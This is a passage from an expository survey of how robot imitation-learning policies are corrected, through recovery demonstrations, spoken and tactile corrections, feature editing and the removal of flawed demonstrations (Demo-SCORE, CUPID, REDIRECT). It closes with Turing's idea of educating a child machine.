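Early correction doesn't filter out the teacher's own habits either, such as the repeated alignments in the table-leg experiment.

### Teaching recovery on purpose

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach to PHIL and collect recoveries deliberately. When a failure looks imminent, the operator first moves the robot back to a situation it knows from training, then demonstrates the rest of the current step. The robot learns from both parts. The tasks on real robots were hanging up a shirt, sealing a container with a lid and packing a takeaway box, all with two arms. *RaC* reports better results than earlier methods while using a tenth of the data and collection time. Attempts in which the robot made more recovery movements also succeeded more often.

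RaC relies on the advantage a robot gains from being able to try again in long tasks, where it has many chances to fail. This fits the theory of compounding error. Moving back to a familiar situation also lets the robot continue with skills it already has.

The findings on PHIL don't show that recovery training is a mistake. Jiang and colleagues left necessary recoveries out of their count and looked only at successful attempts, so they didn't measure how well each robot coped after a real error. A robot that never sees a recovery may move more cleanly but fail the first time something slips. Cloning succeeded with mixed data, which suggests that some late corrections are worth keeping.

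A needless recovery wastes a few seconds if the robot only lifts a cup and lowers it again, but it could cause a spill if the cup is full. Engineers could reduce such recoveries without discarding the skill by giving the policy better evidence of failure, such as a longer memory or a force sensor in the gripper. They would then need to test the robot both in attempts that go well and in attempts that they disrupt on purpose, because a robot that never backs away can look competent in the first test and one that always does can look competent in the second.

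## Correcting a robot with words and touch

Taking over a robot's controls takes some skill, but almost anyone can say what it did wrong or push its arm aside. Suppose a gripper keeps closing just above a carrot, and the person watching says, "Lower the gripper before closing it." The robot's software has to work out what the words mean. It then has to lower the gripper by a suitable amount just before closing it, although the person probably speaks after the grasp has failed. It also has to store the correction, or the gripper will close too high again next time.

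Many correction methods affect only the current attempt. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that a person who shares control of a robot arm can correct its motion for the moment without changing its long-term behaviour. To remove a bad habit, a correction must change something that guides later attempts, such as the policy's weights or a stored rule.

### Spoken corrections that retrain the robot

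In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) split the robot's policy in two. Every four seconds, a high-level policy uses current and recent camera images to choose a command in words, such as "pick up the bag". A low-level policy turns the command into movement.

To teach the low-level policy what commands mean, operators said aloud what they were about to do and then did it by teleoperation. They did this for the steps of the task and for small adjustments, such as moving the left arm closer. They also made mistakes, and a policy trained on all the data might learn to make the same mistakes before correcting them. The operators therefore pressed one foot pedal for a new instruction and another for a correction, so that the researchers could remove the movements leading up to each correction.

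While the robot works, a person can say "stop" and then give a command such as "move to the left". The command corrects the current attempt by temporarily replacing the high-level policy's choice. The software also stores the command with the images from two seconds before the interruption onward, to allow for the person's reaction time. Later training teaches the high-level policy to issue such commands itself, while the low-level policy stays frozen. Shi and colleagues compare this to HG-DAgger, with words in place of movements.

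They tested the method on a two-armed robot that packed three objects into a small bag, made trail mix and wiped sticky sweets off a plate. Spoken corrections during an attempt raised success rates at the stages of each task by 25 to 50 percentage points for the bag, 30 to 45 for the trail mix and 15 to 25 for the plate. After retraining, the robot's success rates without help were still higher than at first, by 20 to 45 points for the bag, 15 to 20 for the trail mix and 15 to 25 for the plate. It had started to correct itself, for example by opening its gripper wider before trying a grasp again. Its original training data contained such corrections, but before retraining it had rarely made them.

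Words can only trigger movements that the low-level policy has already learned. Even when a person could correct it freely, the robot was far from perfect, and Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress depends on the low-level policy. Retraining could also lead to needless recoveries like those that late takeovers cause, though this risk should be lower because the high-level policy's input includes the last few seconds.

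### Do words work better than another try?

The low-level policy in *Yell At Your Robot* learned from many different commands, about 1,200 for the bag task alone. Most VLAs learn from recordings that have one instruction for the whole task, and they often ignore even that instruction. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether five publicly available VLAs could use advice on how to do a task.

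The models attempted four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and failed 684 times. A vision-language model watched each failure and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked a sample of 50 corrections and found that 44 identified the cause of the failure. They then reran every failed attempt from the same starting position, adding the correction to the instruction. For comparison, they also reran the attempts with an inverted correction (for example, "left" instead of "right"), with a neutral sentence urging the model to succeed, and with no added words.

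The plain retry is essential because these models use random numbers to generate movements, so a robot can fail once and succeed the next time from the same position. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of attempts whatever anyone says. Out of 100 attempts, 30 fail, and a second try rescues about 21 of them. A person who gave advice before each second try would see 21 failures turn into successes and might credit the advice. The effect of a correction is therefore

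$$P(\text{success}\mid \text{earlier failure, correction})-P(\text{success}\mid \text{earlier failure, plain retry}),$$

and the first term alone can make useless advice look helpful.

Park and colleagues suspected that the models had never learned how words relate to the details of a movement. They retrained all five on recordings with richer instructions that described the movement in each part of a recording. As a control, they also retrained them on the same recordings with only the original instructions. The table shows how many failed attempts each kind of rerun rescued.

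| Models | Plain retry | Correction | Inverted correction | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public versions | 20.9% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Retrained, original instructions | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Retrained, richer instructions | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 11.8% |

With the public models, corrections rescued half as many attempts as plain retries. The neutral sentence rescued almost as many as retries, so the content of the corrections caused the harm, not the extra words. The retries used new random numbers while the corrections kept the old ones, but switching the corrections to the new numbers raised their rescue rate only to 10.8%.

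After the model was trained on richer instructions, corrections rescued about as many attempts as retries did. The words now affected how the robot moved. The gripper went further in the requested direction with a correction than with its opposite in 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for the other models and 50% expected by chance. But moving as requested didn't reliably lead to success. Park and colleagues suggest that success in these tasks depends too little on the instruction to show the benefit.

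They therefore designed tasks in which only the instruction revealed the right method. In one, a barrier that the cameras couldn't see blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction said to approach from the other side. Whenever any model succeeded, its gripper passed over the barrier. When the instruction specified which end of the carrot to grasp, even the models trained on richer instructions did no better than chance. Their training instructions had mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of objects.

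Timing doesn't seem to explain the result. The models in these reruns received the advice before they started moving, but corrections did just as badly when the failure began at the first step. In a separate test, a second model monitored the public VLAs and gave advice whenever it detected a failure. This lowered success by about 1 point on average, while giving new advice every eight steps lowered it by 13 to 17 points. These results all come from one simulated arm doing short tasks.

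### Turning a sentence into a nudge

Words may help more if something other than the VLA translates them into movement. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) first asked which failures a sentence could fix. They ran π0.5 and another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, on 90 simulated tasks that neither was trained on, and an annotator sorted the failures by instruction.

| What went wrong | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
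|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Wrong object | Takes a can instead of the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Misjudged movement | Closes the gripper a few centimetres too high | 23% | 22% |
| Abandoned plan | Completes the first step but not the second | 5% | 7% |

The CorrectVLA method targets only misjudged movements. A person watches one failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window. During that window, the software adds a small downward movement to the VLA's actions, and then the VLA finishes the task alone.

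In simulation, these corrections rescued 65 of 139 failures in familiar tasks and 33 of 328 in unfamiliar ones. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare them with plain retries, so some rescues may have been luck. However, when a vision-language model wrote corrections in the same format from the same videos, it rescued none of the failures in up to ten tries. Unless the model's corrections made the robot more likely to fail, luck can't have played a large part. Kwon and colleagues think the person's sense of distance and timing is why the human corrections worked better.

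The tests on a real arm are more convincing, because the researchers used the correction in every attempt and compared overall success rates. After they moved the robot's base, it placed familiar objects correctly in 10 of 30 attempts in each of two conditions. When they gave it one corrective sentence for each group of ten attempts that had gone badly, it succeeded in all 30. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because it abandoned the plan.

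The policy itself doesn't learn anything. The software simply replays the correction, which can become a bad habit of its own. If the robot fails in a share $p$ of attempts, and the correction rescues a share $\rho$ of the failures but spoils a share $\beta$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

$$\Delta = p\rho-(1-p)\beta .$$

In one simulated task, putting a mug in a microwave, the robot failed in 9 of 50 attempts. The correction turned 5 of those failures into successes but made 8 of the 41 successful attempts fail, so the success rate changed by $\Delta = 0.10-0.16=-0.06$, or three fewer successes in 50. A fixed correction works best when the robot makes nearly the same error every time.

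### Guiding by touch

By touching a robot's arm, a teacher can show it direction, distance and timing at once. In *Tactile Guidance for Policy Refinement and Reuse*, Argall, Sauser and Billard (2010) put five touchpads on the forearm and hand of iCub, a small humanoid robot. When a teacher slides their fingers along the pads, the robot's hand moves or turns, and the adjustment lasts for the rest of the attempt. The software then adds the corrected attempt to the training data.

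After one corrected attempt, the new policy follows the original demonstrations up to the moment the teacher first touched the robot, and the corrected attempt from then on. If the teacher first touches the robot later in the next attempt, the policy gives some weight to both the demonstrations and the corrected attempts between those two moments. A teacher who corrects only the final grasp therefore leaves the robot's approach to the object unchanged.

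After five demonstrations of positioning its hand to grasp a ball, the robot succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts. It succeeded in all 15 after the first and second rounds of correction, and in 14 after the third. A difference of one attempt means little, but the movements also became less precise after the first round because the corrections varied.

Argall and colleagues also used touch to adapt the policy to a ball in a new place and to a bottle. The original policy failed every time at both, while the corrected versions succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts with the ball and all 15 with the bottle. The researchers saved these as separate policies because they weighted the new data so heavily that it would have erased the original skill.

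### A push as evidence

Argall and colleagues' robot learns where to put its hand but not why. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat a push as evidence of what the person wants. Their robot plans the path $\xi$ that maximises

$$R(\xi)=\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi),$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists measurable features of the path, such as how close it stays to the table, and $\theta$ holds the weight of each feature. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the robot's planned path $\xi_r$ smoothly in the direction of the push. It takes the result, $\xi_h$, as the path the person would prefer, and updates the weights:

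$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,[\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Features that the push increased gain weight, and the robot replans the rest of its path. A push away from one obstacle can therefore also keep it clear of the next.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tested this on an arm that carried a cup at a tilt, too high above the table or over a laptop. For comparison, they used a version that gave way when pushed and then returned to its plan. They pushed the learning version with less force and for less time, and its paths came closer to the desired ones. Participants felt that it understood them better but didn't find it more predictable. It considered only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting, so it had little chance to misinterpret a push.

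With more features, misreading becomes a problem. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person who pushes a coffee mug closer to the table and accidentally tilts it. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and the push changes the two features as follows.

| | Closeness to table | Keeping the mug upright |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the push | 0.2 | 0.8 |
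| Change in the feature | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Weight after updating both | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Weight after updating one | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If the software updates both weights, the robot carries the mug lower but gives less weight to keeping it upright, and it may go on tilting the mug after the person lets go. To avoid this, Losey and colleagues assume that the person means to change only one feature at a time. In the simplest version, the software updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. The person can still correct a different feature a moment later.

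This goes wrong when the accidental change is bigger than the intended one. If the push had brought the mug closer by 0.2 and made it less upright by 0.4, the software would halve the weight on keeping the mug upright and carry it as high as before.

Pushing the robot also can't distinguish between features that always occur together. If a laptop always stands next to a lamp, a push away from both doesn't show which one matters. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes letting people move the objects instead, so someone could move the lamp and leave the laptop. But some versions of the method tended to apply what they learned too broadly.

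The right feature may also be missing from the list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even methods that track their uncertainty assume that one of their explanations is right. If a person pushes the mug away from a plant and the list includes only the table and the laptop, the robot will treat the push as evidence about one of those.

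### Using words to say what matters

FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University, lets people edit the list of features in words. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, argue that demonstrations are good at showing how much each feature matters but poor at showing which features matter. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model makes up to three changes:

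1. **Add:** If no feature covers the complaint, it adds distance from the laptop and writes code to measure it.
2. **Generalise:** It widens the feature from laptops to all electronics.
3. **Mask:** It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The software then uses demonstrations to set the weights, and the robot plans a new path. The edited list carries over to later tasks.

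In seven simulated navigation problems, Lee and colleagues scored each method from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole feature list in one step produced scores between 0.64 and 0.99.

The researchers then gave a simulated arm five corrections, changing the objects on the table between corrections. FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse with more corrections, partly because they had learned irrelevant features. Twelve people also typed their own corrections while watching a simulated robot. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on performance, understanding their intent and avoiding side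 effects. When the researchers combined these corrections with demonstrations recorded on a real arm, FLEX again learned the intended preferences.

FLEX can't use a correction such as "Stay even further away from the laptop", because it concerns how much a feature matters. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which fails for unusual preferences. Generalising could therefore create a habit nobody asked for, such as long detours around a broken phone, and masking could delete a feature that an earlier correction had added for good reason.

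### Combining a takeover with an explanation

FLEX needs a robot that plans from explicit features, which VLAs don't do. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a frozen VLA. A person takes over, corrects the movement and gives the reason, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The robot needs the words to identify which property mattered and the movement to determine where and how far to move.

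From both, a vision-language model writes a short program that calculates a cost:

$$C=g\,(c+\lambda k).$$

Here $g$ is 1 when the correction applies, such as when the mug is near the plate, and 0 otherwise. The term $c$ measures the fault, such as the mug's tilt. The term $k$ guides the robot towards completing the task, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $k$. The software checks the program against the recording. The fault score $gc$ must be higher before the takeover than during the correction, and it must pass a trigger threshold at some point before the takeover. If either check fails, the model revises the program.

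In later attempts, the software tracks the relevant objects and calculates the fault score. When the score passes the threshold, the VLA generates several movements, and the software predicts their results and picks the one with the lowest cost. The VLA's weights never change, but the robot keeps the correction because the program remains.

In simulated kitchen tasks, fine-tuning π0.5 on the takeovers in the style of HG-DAgger helped when the scene was exactly as it had been during the correction, but not when the objects or the room changed. OopsieRecover worked in all these cases. In one task, where the robot had to place a mug in a coffee machine and the objects' positions varied, OopsieRecover reached 84% success with eight corrections, while HG-DAgger reached 28% with at least as many. These tests used the simulator itself to predict the results of each movement, an advantage a real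 robot doesn't have.

On a real robot arm, three to six corrections per task raised average progress through the task from 35.1% to 61.0%. When only the objects' positions changed, the improvement over the uncorrected robot wasn't statistically clear. The method can't help if every movement the VLA proposes has the same fault, so the researchers sometimes add simple movements in fixed directions to the options.

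The trigger could cause needless corrections. Bahety and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest fault score recorded shortly before any takeover while the correction applied. This catches every recorded case, but a low threshold is also more likely to trigger a correction when nothing is wrong. In one test, a program that was learned from a single correction stopped the robot from hitting a coffee machine's steam handle in all ten new scenes. Because the researchers deliberately steered the robot towards the handle each time, the test didn't measure how often the program would interfere with a safe movement.

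## Removing a habit from a robot already trained

Suppose a team has trained the cup-placing arm on all 130 recordings and only afterwards notices that it tips the cup. The team can discard the flawed demonstrations and train a new policy on the rest. Alternatively, it can correct the existing policy by fine-tuning it on the good demonstrations, penalising the bad release during training, or teaching it a better movement for the moment where it goes wrong.

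Retraining without the flawed recordings worked almost perfectly in the cup trials. It took Zhang and colleagues nearly 4 hours for ACT, a small policy trained from scratch, and almost 16 hours for π0.5. That is manageable once, but it becomes a burden when the dataset is much larger, or when the team isn't sure which recordings caused the habit and has to test several guesses.

### Finding the bad demonstrations

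The filter BED judges recordings by how well they agree with one another. Two methods from 2025 also use the trained robot's own attempts. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, worked with demonstrations that had all succeeded. Some of them still made poor lessons. A person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, for example, but a robot that copies this grip may drop it. Their method, Demo-SCORE, works as follows:

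1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save several versions of it along the way.
2. Let each version attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train small networks to estimate, from the robot's joint positions at a single moment, how likely the attempt is to succeed. Each network learns from one version's attempts. Keep the network that best predicts the results of the last version.
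4. Average this estimate over every moment of each demonstration, and discard the demonstrations that score below the average for the robot's own attempts.
5. Train again on the rest.

In a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, discarding demonstrations with Demo-SCORE raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. Adding the robot's successful attempts to the data without discarding anything gave 88.2%. Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0% when it trained its network on only 10 attempts from each version of the robot's policy. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points. In a task of picking a strawberry from a crowded plate, the method mostly discarded demonstrations in which the robot approached the strawberry from above.

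Demo-SCORE judges a demonstration by its resemblance to failed attempts, which is not the same as having caused them. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead estimate how the robot's expected return $J$ would change if one demonstration $\xi$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\Psi(\xi)=-\nabla_\theta J^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$ describes how the demonstration affects the policy's weights, $H$ describes how strongly the data as a whole constrain those weights, and $\nabla_\theta J$ describes how the weights affect the return. To estimate the result without retraining, the method has the robot attempt the task and calculates how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's actions. A demonstration's score is its contributions to successful attempts minus its contributions to failures, averaged over all attempts. If 10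 of 25 attempts succeed, and a demonstration contributes 1 unit to each success and 2 to each failure, its score is $(10\times1-15\times2)/25=-0.8$, which makes it a candidate for removal.

In one test, a real robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place and the rest lifted it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The robot slid it every time and always failed. Demo-SCORE needs some successes to learn from, but CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and after retraining, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

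In another test, the robot had to pull out a book in one of two ways, depending on whether a second book lay on top. It had learned to choose partly by the colour of the background. CUPID raised the robot's success rate from 44% to 84%, while Demo-SCORE seemed to attribute the failures to the second book. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Demo-SCORE because the CUPID team wrote its own version of the method from the published description, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

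CUPID takes about as much computation as training the policy, and the team must decide how many demonstrations to remove. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse. Both methods also depend on success labels, so neither would find a clumsy habit that doesn't stop the robot from succeeding.

### Locating the departure

REDIRECT, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested on the cup-placing arm, starts with a policy trained on 100 good and 30 flawed demonstrations. Someone has already labeled each demonstration as good or flawed, but the label applies to the whole demonstration. Most of a flawed demonstration is fine, so the method first has to find where it goes wrong.

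In each flawed recording, the software picks out the moments when the arm starts to move or reverses direction. For each such moment, it searches the good recordings for the 128 moments with the most similar joint positions and velocities. From these it keeps the four with the most similar camera images, each from a different recording. It then selects the most typical of the four continuations and measures how far the flawed recording's next actions depart from it. This distance $d$ becomes a score,

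$$z=\frac{d-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the median distance when the software applies the same test to good recordings, and $\sigma$ measures how much that distance varies.

The software marks the fault at the moment when the score jumps most from the previous one. If the scores are 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 6.0 and 7.2, it marks the fourth moment, where the score jumps by 4.9. The fifth score is higher, but by then the arm is already off course. In 90 simulated recordings with known faults, the median error was zero, and 74.4% of the estimates fell within five frames of the true moment.

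### Borrowing a continuation

REDIRECT keeps the flawed recording's images around that moment and replaces the actions that go with them. The new actions come from the typical good recording, in their original order and timing. If the fault begins at frame $b$ and the matching moment in the good recording is frame $j$, the lesson for frame $b+\Delta$ is

$$\big(a^{\text{good}}_{j+\Delta},\;a^{\text{good}}_{j+\Delta+1},\;\dots,\;a^{\text{good}}_{j+\Delta+H-1}\big),$$

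where $H$ is the length of the action chunk. In simulation, the software did this for the five frames on either side of the fault as well as the fault itself.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations doesn't teach this, because those demonstrations don't contain the scenes in which the flawed recordings go wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the pairing mattered by training on the same good moments paired with their own images. Success in simulation was 77.8%, compared with 90.3% for REDIRECT. Averaging the four continuations gave 87.7%, and choosing a new source for each chunk gave 82.0%, probably because successive lessons then contradicted each other.

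Placing the edit at random still gave 81.3%. Each lesson covers 50 future actions, so an edit placed well before the fault may still replace it.

### Protecting the rest of the skill

Training only on the edited moments cut the policy's success rate from 68.2% to 39.0%, and the policy failed from 59% of the starting positions where it had previously succeeded. REDIRECT also trains on the good demonstrations at every step to prevent this forgetting.

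Write $g_e$ for the gradient of the loss on the edited moments and $g_r$ for the gradient on the good demonstrations. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The method first scales the edit's gradient to a fixed share $\rho$ of the other's length:

$$\tilde g_e=\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_e\rVert}\,g_e .$$

If the two gradients point partly in opposite directions, the edit would undo some of what the good demonstrations teach. A step called *gradient projection* removes the part that conflicts:

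$$g=g_r+\tilde g_e-\frac{\min(\tilde g_e\cdot g_r,\;0)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r .$$

In a policy with two weights, $g_r$ might be $(10,0)$ and $\tilde g_e$ might be $(-3,4)$. Their dot product is $-30$, so the method subtracts $-0.3\times(10,0)=(-3,0)$ from the edit's gradient. This leaves $(0,4)$, and the combined gradient is $(10,4)$. The edit still changes the second weight, where the gradient from the good demonstrations is zero, but it no longer opposes that gradient on the first weight. If the dot product is zero or positive, the method removes nothing.

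Adding the good demonstrations alone raised success from 39.0% to 86.0%. Scaling brought it to 88.0% and projection to 90.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Uncloning*, found a similar pattern with a different method. Their simulated four-legged robot used two routes equally often, and they wanted it to take only the one they specified. To change the robot's policy, they used a signal from a temporary classifier that recognises the route from the policy's planned actions. The robot completed the task by the right route in 84.3% of attempts when training combined this signal with good examples, in 49.0% with the good examples alone and in 27.0% with the signal alone.

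### Results on a small budget

Zhang and colleagues limited each repair in simulation to 1% of the computation needed for full training. The tasks were picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. On a real arm, the repairs used between 0.8% and 1.7% of full training, apart from one longer run. The table shows the average success rates in simulation and the number of successes in 20 attempts on the real arm.

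| Training | Simulation | Cup, ACT | Cup, π0.5 | Towel folding, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and flawed demonstrations | 68.2% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Then suppression of the bad action | 70.2% | 6 | – | – |
| Then fine-tuning on good demonstrations | 73.7% | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Then fine-tuning with four times the budget | – | – | 15 | – |
| Then REDIRECT | 90.3% | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Good demonstrations only, from the start | 93.1% | 20 | 19 | 16 |

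The flawed demonstrations lowered the simulated robots' scores by $93.1-68.2=24.9$ points. REDIRECT recovered $90.3-68.2=22.1$ points, or 88.8% of the loss, compared with 22.1% for fine-tuning and 8% for suppression. On the real arm, training with REDIRECT took about 3 minutes for ACT and 15 minutes for π0.5.

The results with a fourfold budget show that fine-tuning can also remove the habit, but more slowly. It may not be slower on every model. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, uses the same 130 cup recordings. Most of its success counts match those in the table, but it reports 18 successes in 20 for a π0.5 fine-tuned on the good demonstrations with a matched budget, where Zhang and colleagues report 2. If the higher figure is right, replacement had no advantage on the cup task with π0.5, though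 it would still have one in the simulations, in towel folding and with ACT.

Li and colleagues found that 17 of π0.5's 18 failures before the repair involved swaying and knocking the cups. After the repair it failed three times, each time by dropping the cup short of the target, so the repair had removed the habit. But the repaired robot's grasps still varied much more than those of a robot trained only on good demonstrations, so the edit hadn't undone all the effects of the flawed recordings.

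A test that compares the policy's error on different recordings could also still pick out the 30 flawed ones perfectly, because REDIRECT had changed the lesson in only about 9% of their frames. The policy had kept what it learned from the later parts of those recordings, and Li and colleagues warn that a robot may still follow those parts if it strays far enough off course.

### What the repair requires

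Using REDIRECT requires knowing which demonstrations are bad, and that is harder outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues tried to identify 60 flawed demonstrations automatically in a simulated dataset. All 60 picks were right when they had created the flaws themselves, but only 43% were right when the flawed demonstrations came from less skilled operators.

Each pass repairs only the biggest departure in a recording, though the flaws may differ between recordings. When the 30 flawed stacking demonstrations contained three kinds of fault, success rose from 63.3% to 81.0%, compared with 89.3% for retraining. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested recordings with several faults each, and all their repairs stay within one task on one robot.

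The method also needs a good continuation to copy, from a situation that the good and bad recordings share, so it can't correct a mistake that every teacher makes. In one simulated task that Li and colleagues considered, the flawed demonstrations pushed a block towards the wrong goal from the start. Only 3.65% of the frames they could edit combined a wrong action with a familiar situation, so they didn't attempt the repair.

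### Correction without an alternative

Suppression used the same moments and good demonstrations as REDIRECT. It reversed the sign of the loss on the flawed actions, so training moved the policy away from them but did not provide replacement actions. With ACT, it produced one more success in 20, despite using 50% more computation than REDIRECT. In the simulated pushing task, it lowered the success rate from 74.3% to 61.7%.

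The earlier cup example, in which bad releases happen at a height of 4 cm, shows one reason. If training only pushes the policy away from 4 cm, a robot that releases at 3.5 cm will move down towards the right height, but one that releases at 4.5 cm will move up, with nothing in the training to stop it. A real action chunk for π0.5 contains 350 numbers, and most ways of changing them don't produce a careful release.

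Policies that assign probabilities have a related problem. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions by giving each a score $z_i$, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities $p_i$. A training step of size $\eta$ that makes the bad action less likely changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i \;\;\text{for the other actions},\qquad \Delta z_{\text{bad}}=-\eta\,(1-p_{\text{bad}}).$$

The other actions gain in proportion to how likely they already are. If the same step also makes the careful release more likely, the terms in $p_i$ cancel. The careful release's score then rises by $\eta$, the bad one's falls by $\eta$, and the third action's stays the same. With $\eta=5$, the probabilities change as follows.

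| Action | Before | Bad action penalised | Bad action penalised, careful one taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release that tips the cup | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Careful release | 10% | 5% | 97% |
| Never letting go | 40% | 93% | 3% |

The penalty alone replaces the bad habit with a different one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a paper on language models, calls this the squeezing effect. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) explains that teaching the preferred answer at the same time counteracts the effect in a simple linear model, though not always in a deep network.

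Li and colleagues saw something similar on the real arm when they trained π0.5 to do worse on the flawed recordings. Its successes rose from 2 to 8 in 20, but 9 of the 12 failures still came from the old knocking habit, and the most typical attempt ended with the yellow cup standing beside the red one. In a simulated can-moving task, they compared redirection with more than a dozen other methods, most of them designed to make networks forget data. Only redirection raised the success rate, and several of the others left the robot unable to do the task.

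A robot can sometimes learn from bad examples alone. *Ergodic imitation* (2021) taught a simulated cart to balance a pole using only demonstrations of what not to do. That task has few variables, so ruling out the wrong movements may leave little besides the right ones. Grollman and Billard's robot also learned from failures, but it could keep trying new movements until one worked. The suppressed policies could not do this because they were trained only on old recordings. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses collisions to lower the estimated value of dangerous situations, and trains the robot to imitate actions from successful runs.

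A robot's own recorded attempts may contain the missing alternative to a poor action. *RedFlow* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) matches each poor action chunk with better ones from other attempts, at a similar stage of the task and with the arm in a similar position, then trains the policy away from the poor chunk and towards a weighted average of the better ones. This raised the success rate from 56.2% to 68.2% in simulation and from 56.7% to 74.7% on three real tasks, without human corrections. Averaging could cause problems when the better chunks use different methods, as with the two-handled pot.

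Adding failures to good examples doesn't always help. Sarangi and Sinha (2026) proved in *Learning from Failures* that for single decisions, contrasting successes with failures does at least as well as copying successes alone, if training requires a large enough difference between them and gives the successes enough weight. They also built a task with several steps in which copying successes alone was better at every setting.

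A robot given a spoken prohibition also needs to learn what it can do instead. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) trains robots on instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". It links each instruction to the action it forbids and to the actions it still allows, which here are serving the hamburger or the fries.

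## The comparison with how children learn

People talked about teaching, praising and correcting children, and about children's bad habits, long before they used these words for robots. Engineers now borrow teaching methods from parents, users predict what a robot will learn from a lesson by comparing it with a child, and some writers argue that a machine will behave well if people bring it up well. Engineers only need a borrowed method to work, but users' predictions are reliable only if robots and children are alike in the relevant respect. The argument about upbringing also requires the machine to have whatever makes children respond to their upbringing.

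### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) wanted to build a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He estimated that about sixty people could program it by hand in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child.

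Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection.

Turing defined rewards and punishments by their effects, so a machine could learn from them without having feelings. A punishment makes whatever came just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward makes it more likely. He had taught a few things to a machine that learned this way, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

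In his view, reward and punishment could be only part of the teaching, because they carry so little information. He imagined a child having to discover the text of "Casabianca", a poem that schoolchildren used to recite, through a guessing game in which every "no" was a blow. The same limit applies to robots. An action chunk for π0.5 contains 350 numbers. If each could take only ten values, picking out one chunk would require

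$$350\times\log_2 10\approx 1{,}163\ \text{bits},$$

which means at least 1,163 judgements of "good" or "bad", since each supplies at most one bit. A single demonstration supplies all 350 numbers at once. Far fewer judgements are enough when a policy already makes nearly the right movements, as in the phone-packing fleet.

Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels of communication. A teacher could use rewards to train the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and the orders would then replace most of the rewards and punishments. Demonstrations, takeovers and spoken instructions are such channels. But many VLAs ignore their instructions, whereas Turing's machine would have acted automatically on any order it had accepted.

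Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. The owner of a robot arm that tips cups over, for example, can count the tipped cups but can't find the habit in the network's weights. Turing added that learned processes never produce completely certain results, because if they did, they could not be unlearned. This is true of learning by trial and error, because a robot that always makes the same movement never tries another that could be reinforced instead.

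### Lessons in stages

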